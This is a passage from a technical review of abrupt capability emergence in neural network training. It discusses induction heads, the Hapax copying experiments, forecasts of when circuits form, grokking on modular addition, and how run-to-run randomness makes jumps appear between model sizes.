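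The researchers then tested learning from five examples in the prompt. They separated extractive tasks, where the answer is somewhere in the question, from abstractive tasks, where the model has to produce something new, such as the capital of a country. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Task | Type | Ordinary | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | Extractive | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Find the person named in a sentence | Extractive | 72.0 | 19.9 |
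| Country to capital | Abstractive | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | Abstractive | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Capitalise a word | Abstractive | 78.2 | 59.0 |
| Positive or negative review | Abstractive | 64.6 | 17.4 |

Extractive ability mostly collapsed. Abstractive ability survived on average, with a score of 19.5 per cent across 34 tasks, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Many scores were low for both models, especially in translation, so the comparison is better evidence of whether these abilities can start to develop than of how far they can develop.

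Review classification is not really an abstractive task, despite its label, because the examples already contain both possible answers. When the researchers chose examples whose answers never matched the correct one, the ordinary model fell to 2.7 per cent on this task and the Hapax model rose to 36.8 per cent. Over all 34 tasks, this change put the Hapax model ahead, by 22.1 to 15.1 per cent.

That lead probably overstates how well the Hapax model learned the tasks, so it is safer to conclude that abstractive learning survived than that it improved. Hapax withholds the reward for copying, but it also rewards the model for avoiding any token that has followed the previous token earlier in the text. This is because, by construction, such a token is never correct at the positions that still count toward the loss. In a prompt where each answer follows the same punctuation mark, avoiding these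 tokens means avoiding the answers already given, which helps when the right answer is never among them and hurts when it often is.

In two further pairs of runs with other seeds, the ordinary models' in-context learning score peaked at step 1,600. Accuracy on abstractive tasks, measured with the correct answer kept out of the examples, stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000 in both the ordinary and the Hapax models. It then rose in both at the same time, so removing the abrupt formation of induction heads did not delay the rise.

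The in-context learning score, by contrast, jumped in the ordinary models but stayed near zero in the Hapax models and later turned negative. The researchers recalculated it using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On those texts the ordinary model showed no jump and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable, so most of the original jump reflects copying.

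### Two abilities under one name

The Hapax results limit what the matching shifts in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* can show. Its in-context learning score is similar to the one that Hapax flattened, and was computed on all the text, including the parts that a model can copy. In both studies, training that built less induction also produced a smaller gain in this kind of score. Neither rules out that the data also taught some other form of copying, since Hapax withholds the reward for predicting repeats by any means. The two studies support a claim about copying, and extending it to learning new tasks from examples would contradict the Hapax results.

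The common-cause objection is much weaker against those results. If repetitive text separately taught both induction and abstractive learning, withholding the copying signal it provides should have harmed both. Abstractive learning still developed, so neither the abrupt transition nor the copying signal seems to have been necessary for it. Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax models and still mattered for these tasks, which counts against Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that strong induction heads are a necessary step in their development.

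A weak induction circuit might still have been enough for abstractive learning. The researchers tested this with a stricter version of Hapax that also ignored near-copies, such as the same word with and without a leading space. Copying of random strings fell by 89 per cent, and average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 per cent, or 12.8 per cent when the examples left out the correct answer. The fall in accuracy could mean that abstractive learning needs some induction, but it could also reflect the loss of 52.5 per cent of the training signal, much of it unrelated to copying. The study's random control matched only the milder version. Training a model that ignored a random 52.5 per cent of tokens would show how much of the decline comes from the lost signal.

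The ordinary model may also have used components that the Hapax model did not need. Removing its two strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to nearly zero, whereas accuracy in the Hapax models fell more gradually as the researchers removed such heads. This resembles the case of the second assassin, in that a substitute could do the same job. Here the substitute was no slower, so by the counterfactual standard the start of abstractive learning did not depend on the induction transition, even if the ordinary model's final ability relied on some of the same heads.

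## Predicting when the jump will come

A researcher who knows what produces a jump should be able to say roughly when the next one will come. Fitting a formula to past jumps is much easier, because a network has so many internal quantities that some will match almost any set of jump times. In a fair test, the researcher first fixes the constants, the thresholds and the choice of component, then applies them to training runs that were not used to choose them.

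The forecast also has to beat a baseline that ignores the network's internals. If the jump always comes between 2.9 and 3.1 billion tokens, a forecast of 3.0 billion will always be within 4 per cent, so an internal measurement that does only equally well adds nothing. Barez and colleagues report that in work by van der Wal and colleagues, abilities generally emerged at similar stages under different seeds, although some runs differed substantially. The unusual runs are the best test of an internal forecast, because a baseline based on the usual timing fails on them.

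### A formula from two training settings

Aoyama and colleagues predict when induction heads form from two numbers that engineers choose before training: the batch size *B*, which is how many texts the model sees in each step, and the context size *C*, which is how many tokens each text contains. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters under various settings, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. After dating the heads in each of the 35 models by the first knot in the prefix-matching curve, they fitted

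tokens to formation = *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38,

where *T* = e^13.26, or about 574,000. With *B* = 16 and *C* = 1,024, the two powers are about 5.7 and 13.9, and the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Each step uses 16 × 1,024 tokens, so this is about 2,800 steps. Doubling the context size cuts the number of steps by about 35 per cent but raises the number of tokens by about 30 per cent.

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts are calculated by multiplying a number of steps by the tokens per step (*B* times *C*), which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. This variation alone would produce a strong correlation. A better test is to predict steps in models left out of the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven, in five different splits, it explained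 between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in steps (on a logarithmic scale).

Individual predictions can still be fairly inaccurate. With *B* = 16 and *C* = 1,024, the heads formed at an average of about 53 million tokens over three seeds, compared with the predicted 46 million. With *B* = 128, they formed at about 127 million, compared with the predicted 170 million.

Model size had no detectable effect on when the jump came. Above 350 million parameters, the only evidence for this comes from six Pythia models. Because they all use the same batch and context sizes, the formula predicts the same point for each, about 820 million tokens into training.

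The formula dates the heads, and the ability need not follow at a fixed interval. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to two measures of how well the model completes repeated random strings. Their constants give these dates, in millions of tokens:

| Measure | *B* = 16, *C* = 1,024 | *B* = 1,024, *C* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads' prefix-matching score | 46 | 820 |
| Average rank of the correct token | 56 | 680 |
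| Accuracy | 150 | 950 |

In Aoyama and colleagues' GPT-2 run with 125 million parameters, accuracy rose only slightly later than the other two measures. The fitted equations, however, imply a threefold delay between the heads forming and accuracy rising at the smaller setting, and a short delay at the larger. The fits are too rough to show that rank improves before the heads form. All of these measures concern copying, so they do not show when a model starts learning new tasks from examples. In the Hapax experiments, that learning began at the same time whether or not induction heads had formed abruptly.

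The formula uses no internal measurement, so it cannot show that the heads cause anything. It is more useful as a baseline, because a forecast based on a model's internals should do better than one based on *B* and *C*.

A formula derived from the mechanism would be better evidence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reduces the circuit in its small transformer to three adjustable quantities and derives such a formula. Copying the retrieved label to the output develops first, in a time proportional to the number *N* of item-label pairs in the context. Matching the query to the right label develops next, and attention from each label to the item before it develops last, both in times proportional to *N*². Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole circuit take about four times as long to form, and training runs with different values of *N* followed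 this quadratic scaling.

This seems to contradict the fitted formula, in which the heads form in fewer steps when contexts are longer. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer stretch of natural text gives the model more tokens to learn from in each step and more repeated phrases, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In the small transformer, a longer context only adds the difficulty, because the model makes one scored prediction per sequence regardless of length. The small transformer's result is a real prediction from a mechanism, but it depends on simplifications such as starting every weight at zero, and it does not predict when the heads will form in a language model.

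### A forecast from part of the circuit

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tried to predict when the induction head would form from when the previous-token head formed. For each of five Pythia models, Dong recorded the training step at which the best previous-token head first gave half its attention to the previous token, and the step at which the best induction head first reached a prefix-matching score of one half. The second step number was about 1.241 times the first. If the previous-token head crosses its threshold at step 800, the induction head should cross its own at about step 993.

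Dong then fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models. All six forecasts fell within the 25 per cent margin set beforehand, with a median error of 5 per cent. In OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture, tokenizer and training text, the ratio was 1.244. A version that needed less computation used a single attention score at step 512, before the induction ability had begun to rise in any model, and had a median error of 12.8 per cent. In a control comparison, forecasts from 200 random heads had an error of 42.5 per cent, while those from the previous-token head had an error of 8.7 per cent.

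This is a better test than fitting old dates, but it is easy in some respects. Five of the six held-out models are versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, and all six share the batch and context sizes of the original five. Simply predicting that the heads would form at the same step as before might also have worked well. The comparison with random heads does not test this, because it shows only that an arbitrary head is a poor predictor. The dates are also less precise than a 5 per cent error suggests. Pythia's public checkpoints in this period are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so Dong had to estimate both crossings by interpolation. With other thresholds and methods of interpolation, the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13 per cent.

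Dong's result is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the timing of such jumps is random, although Dong presents it as a counterexample. The timing of a jump could be unpredictable when training starts but become predictable once the first part of its circuit appears. Applying the fixed ratio to Baherwani and colleagues' repeated runs, in which the jump came at widely different times, would test this well.

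The forecast is also more about when the induction head forms than about when any ability appears. Dong found that in-context learning on ordinary text improved at almost the same time as the head formed, while exact copying took about 1.27 times as long as the head to appear. The ability to learn new labels from a few examples took roughly five times as long as the head to appear in the larger models, and never appeared in the 70-million-parameter model.

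### Parts that are useless alone

Dong explains the delay by supposing that a circuit consists of parts that are jointly necessary, so that having all but one is worth nothing. Training then gives the network no reason to keep a partly finished circuit, and the missing parts have to fall into place together by chance. If each missing part has a one in ten chance of being right in a given attempt, independently of the others, one missing part takes ten attempts on average and three take 1,000. In general, the expected wait grows as

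e^(β × number of missing parts),

where β measures how hard each part is to find. Parts that have already formed do not add to the wait.

Dong tested this on an artificial task in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, so knowing all but one of those bits doesn't help predict it. Circuits with three, four and five parts in total, each with three parts still missing, took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to complete. The wait therefore depended mainly on how many parts were missing, as the theory predicts.

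The evidence from language models is weaker. Dong ablated attention heads in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at checkpoints shortly after various abilities had appeared. In 32 cases, the ability was present and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, whereas removing another head chosen at random left all of it. If each of *K* parts contributed an equal share, removing one would leave 1 − 1/*K* of the ability, or between 50 and 83 per cent in these cases. All 32 results were lower than this prediction.

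But Dong had counted a head as a component only if removing it destroyed the ability, which partly guaranteed a large loss. The result shows that the circuits depended on these components once they were working. It does not show that the components had to form at the same time during training, since a network could also build them one at a time, each improving the prediction a little, and come to depend on all of them later. By the final checkpoint, removing any single head from the 410-million or 1-billion-parameter model barely affected copying, presumably because other heads could do the same job.

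The ratio of 1.241 also gives the theory little support. Dong fitted it to data, because the theory gives the form of the equation but not the value of β. For a two-part circuit with one part already in place, a ratio of 1.241 implies a β of about 0.22. In the artificial task, one extra part multiplied the wait by more than 11. Dong accepts that a β as low as Pythia's means that real circuits do not form by blind search. Many other accounts would also predict that an induction head forms soon after the previous-token head it reads from.

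Whether the previous-token head causes the later change is a separate question. Dong tried four times to vary the head's strength and measure the effect on the circuit's formation, but other heads could perform the same function, which confounded every attempt.

A forecast is stronger evidence about causes when the experimenter sets the conditions. Dong also continued training Pythia models on text mixed with repeated passages, and measured separately how the time induction took to form depended on the share of repeated text, the batch size and the amount of earlier training on plain text. Dong then used these measurements, without changing them, to predict the time for three new combinations of these conditions. Two predictions were off by 1.3 and 8.4 per cent. The third was off by 112 per cent, in a run where the share of repeated text was close to the minimum needed for induction to form.

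### Predicting behaviour nobody had seen

A theory of grokking made predictions of a different kind. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed the account of competing circuits that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later criticised. Grokking experiments usually include weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights).

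Varma and colleagues suppose that the network can fit its training examples with either of two circuits, one that memorises the answers and one that computes them by a general rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The memorising circuit forms quickly, but if the general one is more efficient, training can lower the total loss further by shifting weight to it. Accuracy on unseen examples then rises long after training accuracy has become perfect.

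Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule covers new examples at no extra cost. The memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, and at some critical size the two should be equally efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues derived two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported:

- In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising when it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number.
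- In semi-grokking, a network trained on about the critical number ends up with a mixture of both circuits and reaches only middling accuracy on unseen examples.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested ungrokking on addition modulo 113, in which the sum wraps round to zero at 113. One-layer transformers were trained on every pair of numbers until their accuracy was perfect, then on subsets of different sizes. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the full task fell sharply to near zero. The paper's theory also predicted that the strength of the weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, because it does not change which circuit is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided, as predicted.

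Semi-grokking was harder to find. Of 200 runs on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one that settled at 83 per cent accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, which is also consistent with one circuit dominating completely at the critical size.

A surprising prediction that comes true is better evidence than an accurate date because fewer rival explanations would lead to it. Suppose a theory gives an outcome a 90 per cent chance. If its rivals give the outcome a 70 per cent chance, seeing it raises the odds on the theory by a factor of only 1.3. If they give it a 10 per cent chance, the odds rise ninefold. Almost any account of induction heads allows them to form soon after previous-token heads, whereas few accounts of grokking would predict that a network loses a general rule when it merely sees fewer of the same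 examples, at a sharp threshold that does not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

In the ungrokking experiments, the network forgot without training on anything new, and the theory predicted the pattern of the forgetting as well as the forgetting itself. Forgetting alone would not have been surprising, because networks often forget old tasks when they train on new ones.

These results support competition between circuits more strongly than they support efficiency as the reason one of them wins. Varma and colleagues did test efficiency separately, and found that networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the general rule did not. Their theory is incomplete, however, because grokking can also happen without weight decay. It also does not predict when a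 network will grok, since it does not explain why the general circuit forms more slowly or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

### Accurate forecasts without a mechanism

Researchers can also forecast jumps without knowing anything about the network's internals. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did so for jumps between weaker and stronger models. They relied on the fact that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, lets a weaker model rise above chance on it. More examples move the starting point to weaker models still. They described performance as

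performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's pre-training loss, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *B* is the score before that point, and *A* is how steeply performance rises afterwards. A second formula describes how *E* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *c*,

with *k*, α and *c* fitted to the results. Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which models should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

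They fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. They also left out later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method worked. It could forecast abilities that needed 4.3 times as much training compute on the examination benchmark MMLU and 3.9 times as much on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times as much on the other two.

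A tenth of a nat can represent a large difference in scale. In a separate forecast for the LLaMA 2 family, Snell and colleagues estimated that models would begin to solve problems from a hard programming benchmark about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this point would take roughly 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast.

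The forecasts are useful, but they do not show what causes the jump. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. Their two formulas would fit equally well in either case, and neither describes a circuit. An internal measurement could also forecast the jump accurately just because it tracks something that causes both the circuit and the jump.

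Other researchers have looked for warnings in the geometry of the loss landscape, meaning how the loss changes as the weights move. Their main measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the region of nearly equal loss shrinks as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², cutting the permitted rise by a factor of 100 makes the region ten times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/2. With loss *w*⁴, the region becomes only about three times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/4. A change in the coefficient during training suggests that the network has moved to a different kind of solution, even if the loss changes in no unusual way.

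In transformers, estimates of this coefficient have changed at the same points in training as known developments, such as the formation of particular structures. But Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that researchers have mostly matched these changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. They criticize early-warning evidence in general for a similar reason, since nearly all of it comes from researchers who studied a finished mechanism and then traced it back through saved checkpoints.

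Even a successful forecast from the usual coefficient would not identify the circuit responsible, because the coefficient is a single number for the whole network. Researchers have also computed versions for individual attention heads, which could narrow the search, but these take a lot of computation and have so far worked only in toy models.

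## Whether the internal change was itself abrupt

A circuit that formed slowly can still cause a sudden jump in ability. Ablation, patching and formation interventions show whether the circuit affects the ability, but not how fast the circuit formed, so a claim that the internal change was abrupt needs separate evidence.

Calling a change "abrupt" also requires a timescale. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so no circuit appears all at once. One workable measure is the number of steps a quantity takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total rise. If a circuit's strength takes 8,000 steps and the ability it supports takes 500, only the ability changed abruptly.

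### Grokking: a sudden ability from a slow circuit

The clearest example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which describes one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100 per cent, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training set, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

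The finished network adds by rotation, much as a clock face adds modulo 12: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For a given frequency *k*, each number *a* has the angle 360° × *k* × *a* / 113. The network then works as follows:

1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
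3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle of *c*. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

With *k* = 1, for example, 100 has an angle of 318.6° and 20 has an angle of 63.7°. They add up to 382.3°, which is the same direction as 22.3°, the angle of 7. The correct answer is 7, since 120 − 113 = 7.

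At a single frequency, the right answer has a cosine of 1 and the closest wrong answer has 0.998, so the two are barely separated. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

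The researchers used their knowledge of the algorithm to build two progress measures, which they computed at checkpoints throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on rotation for pairs it had previously memorised.

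| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network contained both the rotation circuit and the memorising components. On an unseen pair, the rotation circuit favoured the right answer, but the memorising components added logits unrelated to it. The rotation circuit fits the training pairs with smaller weights, so weight decay then shrank the memorising components. As their interference faded, the right answer came to have the highest logit for one unseen pair after another, within a fairly short stretch of training.

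Restricted loss supports this account because it is measured with everything except the rotation circuit ablated. It began to fall before the loss on unseen pairs did, so the circuit was already useful, but the rest of the network masked its effect. The filter uses the logits for all 12,769 pairs, including the memorised ones, so it could make a memorising network look as if it had learned to add. This effect must be small, because restricted loss stayed high throughout the memorisation phase.

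The cleanup was more abrupt than the growth of the rotation circuit. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, when the embeddings also quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. The jump therefore corresponds to a fairly abrupt internal change, the removal of the old solution. A researcher who had only the test curve and the finished circuit would probably have dated the circuit's formation to around epoch 10,000, more than 8,000 epochs after it began.

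Weaker weight decay made grokking take much longer, and without weight decay or a similar constraint these networks did not grok. This fits the account, but weight decay probably drives circuit formation as well as cleanup, so these runs do not show which of the two determined when the jump occurred. Restarting from epoch 9,400 with weight decay switched off would be a better test. If the cleanup produced the jump, accuracy on unseen pairs should then stay low for much longer.

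*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied both progress measures to other group operations, which combine two elements into a third (for example, two successive reorderings of a list amount to a third reordering). Training went through the same three overlapping phases, and the networks again grokked during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall.

Not all grokking happens this way. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports "fake grokking", in which accuracy on unseen examples rises late in training although no general circuit has formed. It also finds that models use the same internal reasoning paths before and after grokking, and concludes that grokking connects memorised facts to a circuit that already exists. These results come from transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers, and may not apply to ordinary ones. Still, they show that a late rise in test accuracy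 is weak evidence that a circuit has just formed.

### What carries over to language models

Language models seem to have learned a similar way of adding. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of two numbers below 100. All three represent a number as a point on a helix, which encodes both its size and its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models add by combining the two numbers' helices into the helix of the answer. In GPT-J, one of the three, inserting a fitted helix for one number raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own activations.

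Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only finished models, so their results don't show whether the ability arrived through memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence about the order of development. Models trained only on addition used just the slowly varying features, which encode the answer's rough size, and were less accurate. Giving a new model the number embeddings of a pre-trained one restored the accuracy. A language model may therefore have much of what addition requires before it can add well.

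The best evidence about training suggests that grokking was not involved. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of plausible answers. In Pythia 6.9B, the final set of heuristics built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain at the end of training already accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution to accuracy. Ablating about 25 heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy near zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of an older mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

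However, the analysis starts at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic well. It shows that the mechanism grew steadily after the ability appeared, but not whether something more abrupt happened when the ability first appeared.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found grokking in a language model, OLMoE. They count a training text as memorised once its loss is low and stays near its final value, and they measure generalisation by benchmark accuracy after some fine-tuning. They matched groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions, and in each pair accuracy jumped some time after the loss had settled. They call this local grokking, as they found no single moment of grokking across the whole model.

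The sharpness of these jumps is not good evidence. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly. The model therefore got every question in a group wrong at the preceding checkpoint and right at every one after it, so the group's accuracy had to jump, however gradually the model had improved. They also used only ten checkpoints for all of pre-training. The delay between low loss and correct answers is more interesting, but a low loss means something different here, because OLMoE trained on its text only about once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a low loss on text it has not yet trained on.

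Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking transfer to large-scale pre-training, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Many jumps in language models are also not grokking. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking, in which generalisation improves after training loss has settled, from abrupt learning, in which training loss itself drops suddenly. The jump that accompanies induction heads is abrupt learning, so the slow formation of the circuit behind grokking is no reason to assume that induction heads form slowly too.

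### How smooth parts make a sharp whole

Suppose an ability needs three parts, and its strength is the product of their strengths. If all three parts rise together from 0.2 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.008 to 0.73. The ability becomes about 90 times as strong even though each part becomes only 4.5 times as strong.

| Strength of each part | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
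| Three parts multiplied | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Ten parts multiplied | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

With three parts, the final rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds slightly more to the ability than the rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The ability follows an accelerating curve more than a step, and it would need more parts to look like a step.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes a version of this based on chance, to explain why image generators suddenly learn to combine concepts. In each time step, the model has a probability *p* of learning each of *n* basic abilities, and it never forgets one. The chance that it has learned all of them by time *t* is

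(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.01, the chance that the model has learned a given ability after 20 steps is 18 per cent, but the chance that it has learned all five of a set is only 0.02 per cent. After 300 steps, the chances are 95 and 78 per cent. These probabilities rise smoothly, but they describe many runs. In any single run, the model gains the combined ability all at once, when it learns the last of the five basic abilities.

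Each part of a circuit learns slowly until the others have grown, so the parts themselves can also grow abruptly during training, as copying did in Singh and colleagues' ordinary runs. The smooth curves from their clamped runs are therefore not evidence that the circuit formed gradually in the ordinary runs.

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) makes a related argument about inferences that combine several learned relations. A network can make such an inference only after it has learned the relations, and the time this takes depends on how strongly the training facts constrain each one. According to this theory, the same learning process could lead to gradual generalisation, lasting failure or sudden success. If so, no special mechanism is needed to explain why the ability to make an inference appears suddenly.

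Many small contributions can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a wrong answer starts 2 logits ahead of the right one, and each of 200 neurons steadily increases its contribution to the right answer from 0 to 0.02 logits over 100,000 training steps. The right answer overtakes the wrong one at step 50,000, when each neuron is adding 0.01 logits. The model's answer flips, although nothing inside it has changed quickly. This is roughly how *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* explains the model's errors. The model had plenty of relevant neurons for the questions it got wrong, but together they added less to the right answer's logit.

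The sharpness in this example comes from choosing the top answer, not from adding up the contributions. When rising curves are added together, the sum never rises faster than the steepest of them, if each is measured as a share of its own total rise. Barez and colleagues suggest that the abrupt transition in Singh and colleagues' transformer arose from many induction heads whose gradual contributions add up. But addition alone cannot explain the abruptness, and the loss still fell abruptly when the network had only one head in its second layer.

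In grokking on modular addition, one computation overtakes another. Suppose the rotation circuit gives the right answer an advantage that grows from zero by 1 logit every 1,000 epochs, while memorisation gives some wrong answer a constant advantage of 8 logits. The network answers wrongly until epoch 8,000 and correctly afterwards. If memorisation's advantage is also shrinking, the right answer takes the lead sooner and then pulls ahead faster. The below-chance dip that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia models is similar, since performance recovered as name suppression began to outweigh name copying.

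Ablation can help tell these cases apart. If several parts are each necessary, removing any one of them destroys the ability. If many small contributions add up, removing one has little effect, and removing more lowers the right answer's logit in proportion. If an older computation is masking a newer one, removing the older one makes the ability appear earlier in training, as was seen with restricted loss in modular addition.

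### Two clusters across seeds

Jumps between model sizes can also arise from a smooth change in the probability that a training run succeeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained transformers of a range of sizes to add long numbers, using 200 different seeds at each size. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that handled the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the experimenters replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, so a scoring threshold did not create them.

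Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so the experimenters approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU benchmark. They repeated this 80 times per mixture with the smaller model. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of these runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent MMLU, some runs scored near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent MMLU, all of them scored around chance or better. The larger model scored around chance or better in every run at 10 per cent MMLU.

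The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. The experimenters checked it with a dip test, which measures how far results depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. A single-peaked distribution would produce a departure this large less than once in 1,000 times. Loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs. But the higher cluster was often close to chance, so this experiment is mostly about learning an answer format. It also resets only part of a network that was already trained.

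Smaller models were trained from scratch to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler one, which is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Most three-layer runs scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer runs scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero. The larger models were more systematic, but which rule they learned still depended on the random seed.

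An invented example shows how a changing share of successful runs can look like a jump between model sizes. Suppose every successful run scores 90 per cent and every failed run scores 5:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 55% | 51.8 | 90 |
| 4 | 80% | 73.0 | 90 |

The mean score rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 between sizes 2 and 3. If researchers trained only one model of each size, as they usually do, they would see a single clean jump about 62 per cent of the time, but it could come at size 2, 3 or 4. Another 31 per cent of the time, the score would fall at some point as the models grew. The jump in such a series is real, in that one model has the ability and the next smaller one lacks it, but where it occurs depends largely on chance.

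A claim that an ability appears at a certain size should distinguish the smallest size at which any run succeeds from the size at which most runs do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, successful runs on the addition task appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the experimenters varied width, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. In a counting task, no one-layer model could continue past its training length, however wide it was. This suggests a real limit on what one layer can learn. A single failed run does not suggest such a limit if other seeds succeed at the same size.

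The share of training runs that succeed can even fall as models grow. On the counting task, average accuracy dropped over a range of widths before recovering. It dropped because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. A researcher with only one run per width might have concluded that widening the model damaged its counting mechanism.

These results also allow a better test of claims about circuits, which is to compare runs that succeed and fail at the same size. These runs share an architecture and a training recipe, so if the proposed circuit is strong in the successes and absent from the failures, size cannot explain the difference, although something else that varies between the seeds still could. Comparing a small model that fails with a large one that succeeds cannot separate the circuit's effect from the other effects of size.

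To show that networks changed quickly, the two clusters must be present during training as well as at the end, because a run that improved slowly could also finish in the successful cluster. If the jumps start at times spread evenly over half of training and each takes 1 per cent of training, only about 2 per cent of runs will be partway through a jump at any checkpoint in that period. If each jump takes 20 per cent of training, up to 40 per cent of runs will be partway through, and they will fill the gap between the clusters.

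### Testing for abruptness

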